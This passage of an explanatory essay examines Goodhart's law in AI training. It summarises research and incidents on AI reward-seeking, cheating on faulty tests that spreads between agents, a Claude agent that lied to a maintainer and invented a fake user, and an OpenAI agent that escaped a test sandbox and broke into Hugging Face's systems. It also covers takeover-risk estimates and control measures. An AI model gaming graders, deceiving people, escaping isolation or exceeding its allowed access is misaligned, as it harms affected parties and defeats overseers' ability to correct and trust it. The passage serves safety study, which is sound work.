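| Causal | Raising the score does nothing for the goal | Good programs have more comments, so the company adds comments to bad ones |
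| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim games the score | A contractor paid for each passed test writes code that does nothing else |

Luck and exploitation can look identical at first. Suppose two graders each pass 1% of bad answers. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other passes any answer that contains a certain odd phrase, which 1% of bad answers happen to include. A bad answer that passes the random grader once has only a 1% chance of passing again, so training doesn't favor any particular bad habit. The phrase works every time with the other grader, so training will make it more common until most bad answers contain it. By the $P$ versus $P_f$ test, only the phrase counts as adversarial novelty, because a different grader would have led training to a different trick.

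Developers can detect luck by grading the same answers again. To detect exploitation, they need a person or a grader with different flaws. *Embedded Agency* likewise calls the regressional variant the easiest to handle, since people can discount high scores statistically. It calls the extremal variant more frightening, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

Blind selection can produce extremal and causal failures without an opponent, so the label "adversarial" is misleading if it suggests a motive. The amount of search matters more than motive. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends on the tail of the gap between the score and the goal. When that gap has a long tail, pushing the score higher can become useless or harmful.

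Suppose that a grader gives honest work up to 100 points, but one attempt in a million hits a flaw in the grader and scores 1,000. The highest-scoring of 100 attempts will almost certainly be good work, but if there are ten million attempts, the top one will almost certainly have hit the flaw. A flaw in the grader's natural long tail, which rarely matters under light use, will therefore usually produce the top score under heavy optimisation.

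### Models that aim at the grader

Training can preserve a specific trick, such as code that recognises one test, or a general habit of working out what the grader checks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests rarely reveal reward-seeking, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

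Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership valued finishing the task. The researchers then gave every copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

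| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more closely on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, although the strength of the trend varied between sets. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

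Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would score well in training, and that it is far from certain that any will arise.

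More varied training may favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training on ten kinds of task. About 100 of those rounds can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds, only one round can reinforce each such trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

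Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements could help researchers test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

Varied training data is the main remedy for the natural long tail. If varied training also favours reward-seeking, the variety that prepares a model for rare situations could make it better at targeting its graders.

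### Cheating that spreads between agents

Selection can also happen among systems that nobody is training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed it.

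When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat a cheat's acceptance as permission, since they often cited it in their written reasoning. They could also find a working method in the record, where every correct solution they saw had failed. Both explanations could be true, and in both, cheats spread through selection without anyone planning it. A cheat that passed stays in the record, where the next agent can learn it, much as others learned a trick with British cash cards from a criminal.

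The agents did not behave like determined opponents. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Two warnings from honest agents, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that number to two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

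Models also differed, and copying is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. They are still a serious problem for anyone who treats agents as independent, because a test of single agents would have suggested a cheating rate of 7%, and no number of extra single-agent tests would have revealed the 94%.

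### Systems that act against their overseers

A reward-seeking model takes its grader into account but doesn't necessarily oppose it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their experiment can't separate the two, because both kinds of model follow the grader under supervision. But a model protecting another goal would have no reason to keep pleasing graders that could no longer affect it.

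Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, thinks systems like this could soon take control from people. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk at about 50%.

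Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year alone closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. His numbers are judgements, not measured frequencies, and rest partly on how quickly he expects AI to improve. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

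According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, developers reward models in training for getting high scores, not for wanting to help, and models are learning to game the grading. His example is a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. The agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. It lied to the software's maintainer, who stood in its way, and invented a supportive user to add social pressure.

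The agent's actions depended on how a person would respond, so this was more than a random error. It is weaker evidence that the agent had a goal of its own, since everything it did served its assigned task. On Christiano's account, that distinction may not be reassuring, because a system that pursues its score hard enough will treat anyone who gets in the way as an obstacle. Blind selection could therefore produce an opponent that plans.

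AI systems have already shown some of the abilities that a planning opponent would need. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found the model reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its later training. A system with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well until training ended. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought matched its developers' intentions.

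In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. The evidence from 2026 fits both views. It shows that models can reason about the people and processes judging them, but there is little sign so far of a lasting goal that conflicts with both the task and the score.

### The OpenAI agent that left its test

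Brinsa (2026) reports in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent driven by several models left a supposedly isolated test of hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown weakness, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened some of the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do.

Parts of the incident look like an accident. The isolation had an unintended gap, and OpenAI had removed some safeguards. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes a split over a series of such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, between people who see careless security and testing and people who see models about to escape their makers' control. But careless isolation explains only why the agent could leave. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600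 actions, and it is hard to attribute such a long sequence, ending inside another company's systems, to random error.

Hu and colleagues cite the incident as a case of reward hacking that caused real-world harm. Brinsa similarly stresses that the models were taking part in a hacking test and had not developed a political agenda. This reading explains the agent's persistence without assuming a hidden goal. Someone who expects deliberate opposition could reply that the agent crossed a boundary its overseers had set, and that a system with its own aims would need the same skills.

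Repeating the test under different conditions would help to decide between these readings.

| Change to the test | If it was an accident | If training favoured whatever scores | If the agent opposed its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat it unchanged | The agent rarely leaves, and does something different each time | It leaves whenever that raises the score | It leaves when it is likely to succeed |
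| Make leaving useless for the score | No change | It stops leaving | It still leaves if that serves another aim |
| Change whether overseers could stop it, with the same score | No change | Little change | Its behaviour changes |

The last row would provide the most direct evidence of opposition, but finding none would prove little, because models sometimes recognise an experiment as a test and answer accordingly, as Højmark and colleagues found.

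### Sampling, better graders and worst-case guarantees

If failures are accidents, developers can rely on sampling. They can run a system many times, estimate its failure rate with tools like the rule of three, and combine several answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging $E$ answers cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original size but left the bias unchanged. For the agent that overpays three times in four, averaging 25 proposed payments would reduce the variance from 75 to 3, but the company would still overpay by £5 on average. Averaging also has to happen before anyone acts, because payments that have already been sent can't be averaged.

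If a model is learning to exploit its grader, more samples from the same grader won't help, and developers need to correct the grader's flaws. Just telling agents about a flaw can reduce cheating. When Vaid told agents that the test was faulty, copying by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%. Penalising every cheat that a monitor detects is riskier, because it can favour cheats that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what a model learned from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had not detected.

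According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

If a system may deliberately oppose its overseers, good average performance is not enough. A system that misbehaved only when it could succeed might pass a million tests in which it couldn't, and the rule of three could not then be used to bound its failure rate in situations where it could. This is an argument for what security engineers call a security mindset, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky urged AI developers to adopt in a 2017 essay. Engineers with this mindset make a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as they can, because an intelligent search may find ways to break them. An ordinarily cautious engineer who imagines a thief reading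 the password file hides the file better, while one with a security mindset stores the passwords only in scrambled form, so that the system's safety no longer depends on hiding the file.

Yudkowsky has also argued that developers shouldn't build a system that searches for ways past them and then rely on stopping it. He doubts they can do better. In an August 2026 debate (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*), he said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions. His opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed.

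Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, pointed out in 2021 that people make worst-case assumptions for different reasons. One is that something is actually searching for the weakest point. Another is convenience, since a researcher can reject a proposal with a single counterexample without estimating how often it would fail. The second reason can justify a research method, but it isn't evidence that today's systems are opponents.

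Treating every system as an opponent also has drawbacks. In the two-bridge example, spending equally on both bridges to stop a saboteur raised the average flood damage from $5.8 million to $7 million. A developer who spends everything on preventing a takeover may likewise neglect ordinary mistakes that harm people every day. And if no proposal can meet a worst-case standard, the standard doesn't help in choosing the safer of two imperfect systems.

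In 2021, Christiano suggested narrowing the problem by distinguishing low-stakes from high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can't do much harm. Developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes, so only its average performance matters, and a good enough grader can keep that high. In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain the system.

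Developers can sometimes make a setting low-stakes by design. Suppose an agent issues refunds of up to £100 each, and staff must review every batch of 50 before it can issue more. The agent can lose the company at most £5,000 between reviews, whether it errs at random, games its score or opposes the staff. The limit fails if the reviewers can't recognise a bad refund, or if decisions that look harmless add up to something serious.

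Some uses of AI won't fit within such limits. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. His plan begins by ensuring that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, where developers can tolerate mistakes. They must then judge whether that good behaviour will carry over to dangerous inputs. They can't find out through repeated trials if the first failure could be irreversible.
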